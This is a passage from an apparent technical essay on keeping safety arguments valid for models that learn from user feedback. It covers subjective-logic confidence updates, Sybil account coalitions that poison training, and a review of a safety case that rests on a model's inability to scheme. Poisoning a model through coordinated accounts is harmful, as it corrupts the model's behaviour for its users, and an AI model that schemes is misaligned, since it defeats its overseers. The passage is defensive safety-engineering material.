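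*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes how to use evidence from the running system to raise or lower confidence in a claim. Subjective logic divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Adding two failures would lower belief to about 0.67, with disbelief and uncertainty at about 0.17 each.

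Gradual updating suits measurements that vary from day to day, such as prices. It is less suitable when the operator finds a coalition of 300 accounts, because that finding refutes the claim that k is below 200, and years of successful tests don't make the claim true again.

The operator's own decisions can also invalidate the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind was working to give its models some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on. The reviewers recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A company with a per-account limit has a similar conflict of interest, because simpler registration attracts honest users but also makes Sybil identities easier to create. The operator should also revisit the argument after any change to C, the rate limit, the number of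 updates per day or the underlying model, since a new version of the model may react differently to a movement of δ. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.

The response must also keep up with a model that may learn from new feedback every few hours. The operator could hold back contributions from unverified accounts until the checks finish, or keep an earlier version of the model and retrain it without the suspect accounts' contributions. Holding contributions back slows learning from honest newcomers, while retraining leaves the altered model in use until someone discovers the attack.
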